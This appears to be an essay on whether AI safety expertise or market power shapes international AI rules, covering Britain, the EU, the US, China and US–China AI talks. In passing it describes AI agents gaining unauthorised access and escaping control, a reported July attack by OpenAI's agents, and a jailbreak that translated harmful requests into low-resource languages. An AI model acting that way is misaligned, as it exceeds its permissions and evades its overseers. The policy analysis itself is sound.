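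China's broad use of the word could still help AI safety in practice. Its regulators already register AI services and require companies to test them, mostly for content. They could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown without creating a new agency or waiting for a new law. The mandatory standard for AI agents will be an early sign of whether they intend to add such tests.

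## What uneven attention does to international rules

Countries with many AI safety experts have shaped international reports and tests more than they have shaped binding rules. Binding rules depend mostly on governments that control a large market, scarce chips or critical minerals, because those governments can refuse what others propose without serious harm to themselves.

### Two accounts of influence

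In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts can shape policy through "epistemic communities", his term for networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Their influence begins when governments face a problem they don't understand and ask for advice. The experts describe the problem in a way that makes some responses look sensible and others pointless. Some then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where their definitions and tests become routine.

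Haas studied an agreement to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean and found that the governments that supported it most strongly were those in which ecologists and marine scientists had gained the most influence. If AI works the same way, countries with more safety experts will probably have more say over the rules, because those experts write the reports, tests and standards that others adopt.

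In the rival account, influence depends on markets, computing power and the ability to refuse an agreement. In a 1991 study of international communications, Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree they need a common rule but disagree about which one, and that the more powerful state usually gets the one it prefers. A company will meet a European requirement to keep its European customers, even if the EU employs few experts.

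Haas expected experts to matter most when governments are uncertain and the experts agree. AI only partly meets these conditions, because governments are uncertain about it but researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The people who test models for governments probably agree with each other more, so they are a better candidate for an epistemic community than AI researchers as a whole.

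### Who takes part

National shares of the seats on international bodies bear little relation to shares of safety research.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers, 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% |
| Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, 2026 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 of 10 |
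| Backers of the *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | 0 of about 30 | 1 of about 30 (3%) |

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel in August 2025 and allowed at most two members of any nationality. If seats were allocated in proportion to safety papers, the United States would have about eight of the 40 and China about five. Each has two because of the limit, so their equal shares don't show whose experts matter more.

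Nominations to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, have the same problem, because each participating government nominates one person to its advisory panel. Authors and advisers would be a better measure. In the January 2025 edition, two of about 30 senior advisers worked in China, both at Tsinghua University. That is roughly 7%, compared with China's 12% share of safety papers, but one more adviser would have raised it to 10%.

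Counting authors by employer can also mislead. Scott Singer and Jane Munga, who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, work at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, so both would be added to the American total. But Singer studies Chinese AI policy and Munga works in Carnegie's Africa programme, and part of what they bring is knowledge of other places.

The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name may therefore reflect what those two governments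 wanted, though it also describes the network's work fairly well.

Standards committees are even harder to divide by country. SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, gives each participating country one vote. An American organisation runs its secretariat, but the committee's first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post, and its first meeting was in Beijing. To measure influence there, a researcher would need to compare drafts to see whose proposals made it into the final text.

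### Britain's early start

Britain best supports the view that expertise brings influence, since few countries of its size have had a comparable role in any part of AI policy. It held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, launched one of the first two government institutes, and commissioned Bengio's report, whose secretariat it still hosts. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada then set up institutes of their own. The British institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

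But the British government decided to spend money on AI safety first and then hired specialists, some of them from the leading AI companies. Canada had many prominent AI researchers, including Bengio, but opened its institute a year after Britain. A government's decision to move early may therefore matter more than how many experts already live in the country, though this is only a plausible guess based on two countries. Britain also had Google DeepMind in London, close ties to Washington and a seat in the G7, any of which would have helped.

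Britain has had less influence over the agendas of later summits and over what companies must do. France's summit in February 2025 and India's a year later gave more attention to investment, development and access to AI. Britain has no law requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing, so its institute depends on their cooperation.

The European Union has fewer specialists than Britain but more power over companies. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but it must still follow the law to sell in Europe.

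Independent experts nevertheless drafted that code, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The market account explains why companies take the code seriously, but Haas's account better explains its contents.

### What the United States can refuse

The United States publishes more AI safety papers than any other country, but its government has often declined to join international commitments on AI. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, as did Britain. A year later it voted against appointing the UN scientific panel, but the appointment passed by 117 votes to 2. It also did not back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, though it had backed the previous year's edition.

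These refusals are good evidence against a simple version of Haas's account. The number of American safety researchers did not collapse between the two editions of the report, so a loss of expertise can't explain why the government withdrew its support. A new administration with different views is a much better explanation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen this November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi, by contrast, has publicly called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

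The UN formed its panel and Bengio published his report despite American refusal. But that refusal makes binding global rules unlikely, because a treaty without the United States would leave out most of the companies it aimed to restrain.

American experts still have influence abroad when their government doesn't take part. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed a pledge in Seoul to set similar thresholds for unacceptable risk. Chinese companies then modelled their own commitments on the Seoul pledge. The sequence and the similar wording are fairly strong evidence that the idea spread from one document to the next, but they don't show that it changed what companies did.

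### China's own initiatives

China has few AI safety specialists for the size of its AI sector, but it has been active in international AI diplomacy. Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In 2024, China sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

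More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored that resolution. A few months earlier, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had attracted more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. Neither resolution is binding, so governments gave up little by supporting both. The number of co-sponsors is therefore a poor measure of a country's influence, whether it has many safety experts or few.

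China mostly offers developing countries training, equipment and AI models that anyone can download. The journalist Eva Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A ministry that runs its services on a Chinese model may also find it convenient to use Chinese tests and documentation. That would give China influence through markets, but it is unclear whether this has yet changed any country's position on international rules.

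Some evidence from China does fit Haas's account. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or seek power without human approval. Six months later, China's first AI Safety Governance Framework warned that future AI might do both. The meeting may have helped bring these ideas into the framework, but they had been common in safety research for years, so the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

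### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the two governments held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from a commerce ministry briefing. Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September talks. Both also lead the trade negotiations.

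After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would be held by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "artificial intelligence" in its own statements.

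The governments still had to agree on what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. China's emergency guide for generative AI treats some political content as a safety incident, and Washington seems unlikely to want reports of that.

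VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives a more practical starting point. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an alert might follow when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. A working system would need four things:

1. Each government requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents.
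2. The two governments agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.
3. Technical staff on each side check what happened.
4. Both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before their release. Chinese expectations were similar but went further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for common categories and levels of risk, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice.

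Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. They would also have to decide which operations count as major. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, which both governments put in writing, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

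Officials had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but public reports don't make clear whether it took place as planned or what the two sides agreed. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days of 3 December, for the fourth time this year. The two militaries' separate talks on avoiding accidents had also been slow to produce a final text.

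Trade and chips influence the dialogue more visibly than experts do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. China can retaliate with controls on rare earths and other minerals. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China badly needs to stop further export controls. Beijing may therefore value the AI dialogue partly as a way to keep relations calm, whatever it thinks about the risks of AI.

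Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Both views fit the power account well, but they are analysts' judgments and don't show what motivated either leader.

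Even so, much of the agenda comes from people who study AI safety. Safety researchers were studying testing before release and agents that escape control well before the presidents took up these subjects. July's attack by OpenAI's agents may have done more than any report to bring them to leaders' attention, but nobody has separated the effect of the attack from that of the reports. If the governments staff the incident channel from their AI testing bodies and adopt the thresholds those bodies propose, that would be much better evidence for Haas's view than similar wording in speeches.

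### Countries that use other people's tests

A country with few AI experts may have to adopt definitions and tests from abroad without being able to judge them. Developing countries often adopt standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards there. A country that adopts a standard for what surveillance cameras should record can settle a question about privacy before its legislators have discussed it.

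Tests made elsewhere can also miss local dangers. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have since improved their safeguards, so these figures don't describe current models. But a government that relied on an English test would have concluded that GPT-4 was safe, even though many of its citizens could easily have got dangerous answers from it.

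The usual reply is that shared methods save countries with few experts much work. Suppose ten countries each hired 30 testers at about $454,000 a year per person, the amount implied by the Institute for Progress's figures for the American centre. Together they would spend about $136 million a year. If they shared one team of 30 and each employed three local experts, they would need 60 people and spend about $27 million. Salaries would be lower in most countries, but the proportional saving would be the same. Many governments already rely on American or European assessments of new medicines for similar reasons.

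This is a strong argument for sharing tests of dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The argument is weaker for tests involving fraud, election rumours or advice on local law, which depend on language and institutions. The three local experts in the example are therefore essential for identifying what the shared test leaves out.

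The network of institutes has tried to address the language problem. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise that tested models in ten languages, and safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya, the only African founding member, took part, and Swahili was one of the languages. The exercise also covered Farsi and Telugu, although neither Iran nor India was a founding member, so a country doesn't have to be a member for others to test its languages. But the exercise didn't include Hausa or Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak.
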